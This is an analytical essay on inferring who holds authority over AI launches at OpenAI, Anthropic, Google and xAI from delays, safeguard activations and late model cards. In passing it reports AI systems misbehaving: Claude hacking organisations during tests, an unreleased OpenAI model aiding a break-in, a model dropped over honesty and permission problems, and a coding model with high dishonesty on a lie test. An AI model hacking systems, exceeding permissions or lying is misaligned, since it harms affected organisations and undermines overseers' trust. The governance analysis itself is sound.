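The table is based on the assumption that outsiders know about the objection and know that leadership wanted to launch. For GPT-6.1 Astra, they know neither. If Altman had already lost interest in the model, he gave up little by cancelling it, and the safety body may not have had to persuade anyone. The ratio is 1.5 because this information is missing.

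How much OpenAI gave up also needs checking, because the word "cancellation" can exaggerate it. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the announcement. Israel National News reported that more models were due soon. According to Digital Trends, the company planned to find out why the model had become worse and to keep refining the underlying system, which could become part of a later GPT-6 model. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays Reuters, reported that OpenAI had abandoned the launch and given no new date. A mapper should enter "no release planned under this name" and check the next model in the series. If that model does better on honesty and permissions, the safety explanation becomes more credible. Publicity becomes the better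 explanation if OpenAI releases a nearly identical model under another name a few weeks later.

By the same measure, the open-weight delays cost OpenAI little. It was giving gpt-oss away under a free licence, so waiting a month cost it no direct sales, though the wait gave competitors time to release their own models.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. News reports ran several decisions together, but the essay describes three that a mapper should record separately:

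- Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests.
- It had delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had moved the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January.

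The six-week figure applies only to the third decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei writes that the old and new dates for pretraining are "at least six weeks" apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the figure to the latest model's public release, although the passage he quoted on the pause in general releases gives no length. Anyone mapping these decisions from his headline would expect a mid-January launch, which Anthropic never promised.

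The first decision also confirms that some delays are invisible to outsiders, who learned that Anthropic had pushed back unannounced launches only because Amodei chose to mention them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its Mythos and Fable lines. From outside, Anthropic would have seemed to be launching at a normal pace. The pause covers only general release, so a launch limited to selected customers wouldn't contradict it.

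Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed pretraining "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and not because of a safety or security incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. His denial covers the reason for this delay, not whether the company had had incidents. According to KTVU, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. A few weeks before the essay, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A finding like that could prompt a company to slow down even without an incident.

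Amodei presented the delay partly as an example to others. In the essay he called for legislation, including government power to block the training of risky models, and wrote that Anthropic wanted to show "by example that responsible practices are possible". This stated aim of influencing competitors and lawmakers is compatible with a sincere concern about safety.

The timing also raises a question about investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised \$81 billion, and Amodei's essay appeared eleven days later. Pretraining was due to start in November, and Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently decided", so the company could have made the decision before or after its shares began trading. The prospectus, published before the shares were sold to the public, may contain an earlier description of the schedule or of who can change it.

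Anthropic described its plans for the extra time more fully than OpenAI did in 2025. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The clusters make it harder to separate the causes of delay, because a lab waiting for secure servers is delayed by both security and compute.

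The table below shows the verdicts these changes give for the links on Anthropic's map, except those that expired in February 2026, which this event can't test.

| Link | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can pause development whenever it sees fit | Supported, with the executor still unknown | The company delayed training without citing an incident or a rule that required it |
| The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve launches | Untested | Amodei wrote "we", and the reports don't mention the officer |
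| The board oversees the policy and doesn't approve individual launches | Untested | The reports don't show whether the board discussed the delay |
| The Trust receives briefings, can request external review and approves the reviewers | Untested | METR, SecureBio and Accenture have evaluators inside the company, but the reports don't show who chose them |
| The Trust can't stop a launch directly | Untested | The reports don't show that the Trust wanted to stop one |

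For the first link, the rival map is that Anthropic pauses only when an incident or a rule forces it to. An announcement like this one might have a probability of 0.10 if the company does pause on its own initiative. Under the rival map, it would require a hidden incident or an unmentioned obligation, so its probability might be 0.02. The ratio is 5, which turns even odds into an 83 per cent probability that Anthropic pauses on its own initiative. If a reader who distrusts Amodei's denial doubled the second figure to 0.04, the result would be 71 per cent.

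The chief executive's announcement is little evidence of who made the decision. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, because he would probably announce a delay of this size whether he had chosen it himself, the Responsible Scaling Officer had insisted on it or the board had voted for it.

It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called the delays to releases and internal use "costly" and the six weeks very substantial, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors don't appear to have treated the delay as a serious loss. Other news could have moved the price, and the shares had already fallen a long way from their first-day high. The transfer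 of more than 100 employees to security work is probably a better measure of the harm, because those employees aren't improving the next product.

Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it weren't satisfied with its progress by January, so a mapper can write down a prediction in advance. If that standard is a real constraint, Anthropic should either extend the delay or explain, when it begins pretraining, what it improved and how it judged the result. Starting in January without that explanation would be weak evidence that the date mattered more than the standard. The most informative outcome would be an extension that someone at Anthropic had publicly argued against, because it would show whose view prevailed.

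## Safeguards switched on for a new model

Under safety frameworks, a named official receives a model's evaluation results and decides whether the model needs stricter protections, which are then put in place. In practice, developers often build the protections before they have the results. When they do, a safeguard activation, in which a developer announces that a model will run under stricter protections than earlier ones, is a weak test of an authority map because it reveals little about who could have stopped the launch.

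### The chain in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic first announced stronger safeguards for a new model on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had released every earlier model under ASL-2, its baseline set of protections. ASL-3 adds defences against people who want to use a model to make weapons, and against criminals and other non-state attackers who want to steal its weights (trained parameters).

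The threshold at issue is called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by being able to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in version 2.2, which had taken effect eight days earlier with a narrower security standard, sets out the steps:

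1. Staff check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one they tested fully. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods is enough to count.
2. If it is, they test it fully and write a Capability Report.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report shows that the model is safely below the threshold.
4. If it doesn't, the company acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. It applies ASL-3 and checks that the model doesn't need ASL-4.
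5. Staff write a Safeguards Report, and the same two people decide whether the protections meet the standard.
6. If they decide to go ahead, they first share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Under the fourth step, nobody has to find that the model is dangerous. Failing to show that it is safe has the same effect.

The policy also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer two powers for which it didn't require the chief executive's agreement. The officer could order a full assessment of any model, and could cap further training of a model just below a threshold until ASL-3 measures were in place. The second power is the closest version 2.2 came to giving one person the authority to call a halt, though it applied to training and not to launches.

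### Claude Opus 4

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. After that launch, and before it had the test results for its "next, most advanced model," Anthropic decided to give that model ASL-3 protections even if it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before its policy required them and expected to need several attempts to get them right.

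Anthropic then tested the new safeguards on the old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. With HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, Anthropic rewarded outsiders for finding universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a system's protections. The bounty and other attacks by testers revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found fixes for them.

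The security work also started well before the launch. Anthropic added more than 100 controls, and 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent expected under the policy. A company could hardly do all this in the weeks between a test result and a release. Anthropic had published an outline of its planned ASL-3 safeguards, including the classifiers, in October 2024.

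Anthropic provisionally activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how the company distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one that it treats as if it had. The protections were the same either way, so the distinction made no difference to users on launch day. It matters for mapping who decides, because nobody had yet made the finding that was supposed to trigger the protections. Anthropic can also remove them later if it concludes that the model is below the threshold.

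Anthropic's two accounts of the activation, both from launch day, don't quite match. In the longer report, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, which makes the protections compulsory under the fourth step of the policy. In the shorter announcement, it wrote that it had "proactively decided" on them, and that the policy "allows" it to use a higher standard than it is sure it needs. If the protections were compulsory, the two officials had no choice once they had seen the tests; otherwise, someone chose to activate them. The documents also differ on timing. The report puts a firm decision soon after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the announcement says that at that point the company only "anticipated that we might do this".

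### The same-day launch of Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and left it at ASL-2, citing test results. Claude Opus 4 did better at tasks about acquiring viruses, behaved more worryingly with expert testers, and was better at using tools over several steps. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but "did not approach" the level of concern.

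The split between the two models rules out one rival map, in which Anthropic applies new protections to every model it launches after a certain date. It is much weaker evidence against a map in which the company had reserved ASL-3 for its flagship. The decision after Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered the "most advanced" model, which was always going to be Opus. If the split had a probability of 0.8 when test results determined the protections and 0.7 when the earlier plan did, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, which only slightly favours test results. A smaller model that scored badly on safety tests and received ASL-3, or a flagship that scored well and didn't, would distinguish the two maps.

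| Link | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 only after finding that a model has crossed a threshold | Contradicted | It had made no such finding when it launched Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic starts building protections only after testing the model that needs them | Contradicted | It decided after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tested the classifiers on that model |
| Anthropic rules out the need for the next level before launch | Supported, against a map in which the tests follow release | It published its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 on launch day |
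| Test results determine which protections a model gets | Supported against a uniform rule for new models, untested against a rule for flagships | Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 |
| The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Untested | Anthropic attributes each decision to "we" |
| The Responsible Scaling Officer could block a launch | Untested | Neither account mentions an objection |

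The event shows that a mapper would be wrong to draw the chain as a sequence in time. Anthropic did not necessarily break its own rules, because the two contradicted links are stricter than anything in the policy.

Version 2.2 required the two officials to reapprove the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. The first renewal, due by about May 2026, would have been another test of who decides. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so the test never took place in its original form.

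### OpenAI's High designations

OpenAI's framework has a similar chain, in which the Safety Advisory Group judges the test results and the safeguards before leadership decides. However, OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even without a formal determination. Early preparation is therefore consistent with the published map.

OpenAI has twice launched a model after announcing that it was preparing for the High level. In June 2025, while its models were still approaching that level, it described its strengthened biological safeguards, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive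 evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

The second case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025) had reported two months earlier that the company was assuming its new models could be that dangerous. OpenAI also planned a Frontier Risk Council of outside security specialists. A map should show the council as an adviser because the article gives it no role in approving launches.

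In both cases the preparations were public before the model was released, so the launch couldn't show whether anyone would have held the model back without them. After the February launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework requires at the High level against misalignment, in which a model causes harm on its own initiative. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

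The framework gives some support to both readings. In its list of requirements for High cyber capability, OpenAI asks for safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no condition about autonomy, so the critics' reading follows the list more closely. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the neighbouring description of the risk. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't act alone for long has fewer ways to cause this kind of harm.

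Who settles such an ambiguity matters for the map. The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say on whether a model is covered, but it doesn't give anyone the final say on what a requirement means. If the mapper wrote the link as "a High cyber designation always brings misalignment safeguards", the launch contradicts it if the critics have the facts right. If the mapper added "when the model also has long-range autonomy", outsiders can't test the link until they know how OpenAI judged that ability.

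### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a stricter test, because Critical is the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development and not only before release. OpenAI also published more dates for it than for the earlier models:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused the running of frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | The break-in at Hugging Face |
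| After the break-in | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some training of Astra | The break-in |
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Test results and expert assessments |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused | The break-in and Astra's capabilities |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
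| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Further tests |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

The events at OpenAI in August followed the order of the chain more closely than those at Anthropic. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that evaluations from the previous few days had led it to a conclusion "last night", and it announced the pause the next day. But the company was already tightening its controls because of the break-in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes strict controls after the incident and further ones "soon after", when OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical.

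One change is easier to attribute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had already required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations that involve tools. After its determination of 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. A dated change for one model that uses this much computing power might have a probability of 0.40 if test results trigger safeguards and 0.05 if only incidents do. That ratio of 8 would raise the probability that test results trigger safeguards from 50 to 89 per cent. The figures are guesses, but the direction is easy to defend, because Astra hadn't taken part in the break-in, so the break-in alone doesn't explain why Astra got its own rule.

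Who made the determination is still unknown. The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September all use "we", and none mentions the Safety Advisory Group, which was supposed to review the results under the framework. The links involving the group and the chief executive are therefore untested.

The post of 18 August identifies who should pause an activity, a power that usually isn't assigned to anyone. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Someone mapping who decides at OpenAI can add this as an explicit link, but only for single workloads. If a senior manager were reported to have cancelled a pause these teams ordered, that would show how much authority the teams have in practice.

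It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development of a Critical model until it has set a standard for the model's safeguards. On 7 August the company paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. If the rule already applied that day, the partial pause looks like a breach, unless the new controls counted as the missing standard. If the rule applied only from 1 September, when OpenAI declared Astra Critical, the company already had safeguards that it considered good enough for release, so the rule didn't require a halt. Anthropic settled this question in its policy by treating a threshold as crossed if it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards on a model "forecasted to reach" Critical but doesn't apply the halt to it.

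The verdict is untested, and the dates suggest a reason to expect the same result next time. OpenAI decides when to make the declaration, so it can wait until the safeguards are ready, and the rule then won't delay the launch.

OpenAI did fall short of a smaller expectation. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described that update as future work, and two weeks later it declared Astra Critical.

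### Ready safeguards and halt authority

If engineers finish a model's safeguards before its planned launch, the safety body has nothing to object to and the model goes out on time, whoever has the authority to halt it. Observers therefore can't tell from the launch who holds that authority.

Suppose a lab plans 100 launches of models near a threshold, and its safeguards are ready in time for 90 of them. Those 90 go ahead whether the safety body's decisions are binding or advisory. Of the other ten, a binding body holds back nine and accepts temporary measures for one. An advisory body persuades leadership to hold back four, and the other six launch with weaker protections than they should have. Outsiders can't see the weakness, so they count 91 protected launches if the body's decisions are binding and 96 if they are advisory. If leadership had publicly promised a date for each of those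 ten models, an advisory body might persuade it to hold back only one.

| Event | Probability if binding | Probability if advisory | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the binding map, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch with stricter safeguards | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Model held back until its safeguards are ready | 0.09 | 0.04 | 2.25 | 20% |
| Same, after leadership promised a date | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 | 50% |

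The first row covers Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. Such a launch lowers the estimated probability that a safety body has a veto by half a percentage point, so it is not proof of one.

The early work may be an anticipated reaction, if staff expected the officials to refuse a launch without it. Anthropic's wish to have protections ready "before they might actually be required" fits this reading. The company would hardly have added 100 security controls and accepted slower, more expensive answers for a policy that nobody took seriously. Early preparation is decent evidence that something made the company take the threshold seriously, but it doesn't identify which controller did. Customers, insurers, fear of bad publicity or a chief executive who cared about the risk could have had the same effect as the officials.

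### A finished model without finished safeguards

Much stronger evidence would come from a lab that had finished a model, wanted to sell it and held it back because the safeguards had failed a test. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't conclude that the protections meet the standard, Anthropic "will restrict model deployment and further scaling". But the same two people can first approve interim measures that give equal assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If those measures fail, the company must withdraw a model already in use or, where the problem is security, delete its weights. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions rarely, so a mapper could wait years for a clear case even if the policy was working as intended.

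Astra comes closest to meeting the stronger test but still falls short. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened and tested protections, and 27 days passed between the first warning and the launch. But OpenAI hadn't published a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't measure the delay. It had also paused some of Astra's training, so it's unclear whether there was a finished model to hold back in early August. And no account identifies anyone who wanted to launch sooner.

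Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features at first. Like Anthropic's interim measures, staged access lets a lab meet its own standard without postponing the whole model. The restricted features still allow a smaller version of the stronger test. If OpenAI sets a date for wider access and misses it because a named safeguard isn't ready, a mapper can record that as a delay with a known cause.

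Two other models were not released, but neither was waiting for safeguards. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in. Almost any leadership would have done the same after a break-in, so the deactivation, like the training pauses, is weak evidence of whether a safety body is binding or advisory.

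## Model cards published after the launch

Outsiders usually expect a lab to test a model, review the results, approve the launch and publish the model card before releasing the model. A card that appears weeks after release directly shows only that the lab published it late, though critics often conclude that the lab also skipped or rushed its tests. The mapper has to check the other steps separately.

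### Checking the order of steps

Conformance checking compares what an organisation did with what it was supposed to do. It comes from process mining, a field that studies organisations through the dated records their software keeps. According to the literature review *Conformance checking* (2020), the method needs an event log, which lists the recorded steps in order, and a model of the process. According to *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020), this model is usually "de iure", meaning that experts set out how the process should ideally run. An AI lab's safety framework can serve as such a model.

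The analyst then lines up the two sequences, which produces three kinds of move:

- A synchronous move is a step that appears in both sequences at that point.
- A model move is a step that the process calls for but the record lacks at that point.
- A log move is a step that the record contains but the process doesn't allow at that point.

The best alignment is the one with the lowest total cost. Here synchronous moves cost nothing and the other two kinds cost 1 each. *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) gives the usual formula for the fitness score, which runs from 0 to 1:

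**fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost in the worst case)**

In the worst case, no steps match, so every step in both sequences counts as a mismatch.

OpenAI's deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports, makes a good example. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 and dated OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) 25 February. The company wrote in the card that it had carried out safety tests and governance reviews before the launch. If that is true, and if approval followed the reviews, the alignment looks like this:

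| Claimed process | Record for deep research | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | Synchronous |
| Review | Review | Synchronous |
| Approve | Approve | Synchronous |
| Publish card | (nothing) | Model move |
| Launch | Launch | Synchronous |
| (nothing) | Publish card | Log move |

There are two mismatches. The worst case would have ten, five from each sequence, so the fitness is 1 − 2/10, or 0.80.

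The score doesn't show whether the card was late or the launch was early, because an equally good alignment matches the two card steps and treats the launch as the step out of place. It also ignores elapsed time, so a card published one day late gets the same score as one published six weeks late.

A more serious problem appears if a lab launches first and then tests, reviews, approves and publishes. Four of the five steps are still in the claimed order, so the fitness is again 0.80, although this lab released an untested model and OpenAI, by its own account, didn't.

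Comparing the steps in pairs fixes this. Five steps make ten pairs. In OpenAI's record, one pair is in the wrong order, the model card and the launch. In the record of the lab that launched before taking any of the other steps, four pairs are in the wrong order. The mapper should therefore report which pairs are out of order and put the score in a footnote, if anywhere.

Missing dates also distort the score. If the public record contains only a launch and a later card, the three undated steps count as model moves, which makes five mismatches out of a possible seven and a fitness of 0.29. The same lab would score 0.80 if the record showed that it completed those three steps in order before the launch. A mapper who reports only the lower figure is treating the missing dates as proof that the lab skipped the steps.

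### Late and missing cards

The table uses the fields from the event record. Google and xAI sometimes give only the date of a card's latest update, which can be later than its first publication. For those cards, the lag shown is a maximum.

| Model | Launch | Card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
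| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | 42 at most |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | By 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 (safety overview) | 0 |
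| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | 13 at most |

The lag for deep research depends on the access tier. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who pay \$200 a month, could use the tool. The next day OpenAI added a note to *Introducing deep research* (2025), promising a card "when we widen access to Plus users", who pay \$20. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that Plus users were getting access on 25 February, the day the card came out, and linked to both announcements (Willison, 2025). OpenAI therefore kept its promise, with a lag of 23 days for Pro subscribers and none for Plus users. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, nevertheless counted the release among the industry's failures, because the public had been without a card for weeks.

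Google's promises were older and broader. In July 2023 it pledged at the White House to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the state of the art, including the results of adversarial testing. The pledge set no deadline. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a report, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that Google had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release and that a model card was forthcoming.

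Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called the model a "preview" and denied going back on its commitments. Critics replied that the preview was already available through two Google products and that the company was offering it to American college students. The model card Google later published had six pages and few safety results. In an open letter that August, sixty British lawmakers still accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

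The mapper needs the original card for this case because Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card by its update on 27 June 2025. Using that date would turn a lag of 22 days into 94. A saved copy of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the publication date as 16 April. The list also has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released only as an experimental model.

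OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a model card. A spokesperson said that it "is not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, quoted in AllSides 2025). This explanation fits the wording of the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, because OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the company's limit for release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had passed that limit. OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini two days later with a card, so it was still publishing cards for models it considered important.

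The GPT-4.1 case raises the question of who classified the model. It can't be used to test the Safety Advisory Group's power to settle borderline cases, because the version of the framework with that rule came out the day after the model did.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had fewer commitments to break. It had published a draft safety framework and then missed its own deadline for a final one, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in a catalogue of models that Microsoft sells, gives the release date as 9 July 2025. Musk's team presented the model one day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages, and never mentioned the episode in an hour-long demonstration (Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025)). There was still no card on 17 July, when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok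 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to its absence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI and so at a competitor, complained that it was "unclear if any safety training was done", Futurism reported.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the words "last updated" and the date 20 August. It was the company's first model card, according to the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and it came out together with the final framework. On launch day, then, xAI had neither a habit of publishing cards nor a finished framework that required a review.

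### Testing, review and publication as separate links

Critics of a late model card tend to reject three claims at once: that testing came before launch, that review did too, and that publication is a condition of launch. A late card is evidence against only the last claim, because a lab can finish its tests and reviews, release the model, and then spend three weeks on editing and legal checks.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, wrote of Gemini 2.5 Pro that "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the late, thin card suggested Google hadn't finished its tests. He also raised another possibility, that Google had finished them but had a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to every user. Either explanation would account for the missing card, so its absence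 doesn't show whether Google had finished testing.

| Model | Testing came before launch | Review came before launch | Publication is a condition of launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Supported, on OpenAI's word | Supported, on OpenAI's word | Contradicted for Pro users, untested for Plus users |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Untested | Untested | Contradicted |
| GPT-4.1 | Untested | Untested | Contradicted, unless the link covers only frontier models |
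| Grok 4 | Untested | Untested | Contradicted |

Deep research gets better verdicts because OpenAI's note of 3 February, one day after launch, already reported the model's risk rating as Medium. OpenAI could hardly have produced that rating overnight if it had started its evaluations after release. The later card attributes the rating to the Safety Advisory Group, though under an earlier version of the framework than the one behind the map of OpenAI. The verdicts still depend on OpenAI's honesty, since no outsider confirmed when the group met.

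Even so, the link between testing and launch holds only weakly. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that it used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". Deep research therefore supports the claim that the lab tested before launch, but contradicts the claim that it had finished testing by then. Bankston's suspicion about Google was reasonable because OpenAI had done something similar two months earlier, but it remained unconfirmed.

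Google's statement of 2 April is relevant to review as well as testing, because the company uses "assurance evaluations" to mean those that staff outside the development team run to inform governance and release decisions. However, the spokesperson gave no dates, results or names, and a company would probably make such a statement whether or not the evaluations were complete. The verdict in both columns therefore stays "untested".

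Google wrote in its model card that it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the report for the 2.5 series would come after the series became generally available. So Google didn't make the fuller report a condition of even the final release, which is a stronger point than its critics made.

The verdict for Plus users of deep research needs explaining, because the card appeared on the day they got access. OpenAI had promised to publish the card when it widened access, which it expected to do in about a month, but it never promised to delay access if the card wasn't ready. A rollout that OpenAI said it had delayed because of an unfinished card would test whether it holds back access until the card is ready.

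xAI's later cards include the claims that outsiders had missed in July. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) the company wrote that it had evaluated the model "prior to release". In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) it described pre-deployment testing "largely similar" to that in the Grok 4 card. The comparison may mean that xAI had tested Grok 4 before launch too, or only that it used the same tests, so it doesn't settle the earlier case.

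A model card published on time can be stronger evidence of a problem with review than a late one. In August 2025 xAI published its final framework, which said that a model should be deployed only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose card reported a rate of 71.9 per cent, according to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued in the card that the result wasn't a serious concern for a coding tool. The launch contradicts the link "xAI doesn't deploy a model that exceeds its limit". The evidence was in the card's contents, so checking only whether the card was late would have missed it. The card doesn't show who at xAI decided to release the model despite knowing the result.

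### What California and the EU now require

None of the promises in these cases had the force of law. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A model card can serve as the report. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the duty applies to all frontier developers. Large developers, those with revenue above \$500 million a year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

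Most of the explanations from 2025 would now fail or need different evidence:

- Calling a model a preview wouldn't help, because under SB 53 a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use it, unless they have it mainly for development or evaluation.
- "Not a frontier model" is now a claim about computing power. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in training, according to the National Law Review, and a model's rank among its developer's other models is irrelevant. Labs seldom publish the figure, so outsiders may not be able to check the claim.
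- One report for each family of models would be too few if later versions are substantially modified.
- Publishing when access widens would be too late if paying customers already have the model.

For a model above the threshold, a late card therefore means that the lab broke the law or believes that an exemption applies. It still doesn't show that testing or review was late. The law changes the evidence on the publication link. When publication was voluntary, a lab's record of always having its card ready was evidence about its own rules. Now every lab has a legal reason to be punctual, so a punctual card barely helps to distinguish a map with an internal publication rule from a map without one (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). A late card is now more informative, since a lab would have to accept a penalty of up to \$1 million to launch without one. That is a small sum for the largest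 labs, but a public enforcement case would do them more harm.

A report that a large developer publishes on time is also better evidence of testing than a 2025 card was, because the developer can't summarise an assessment it hasn't made. But the law doesn't require anyone to approve the report, so it doesn't give any regulator the authority to halt a launch.

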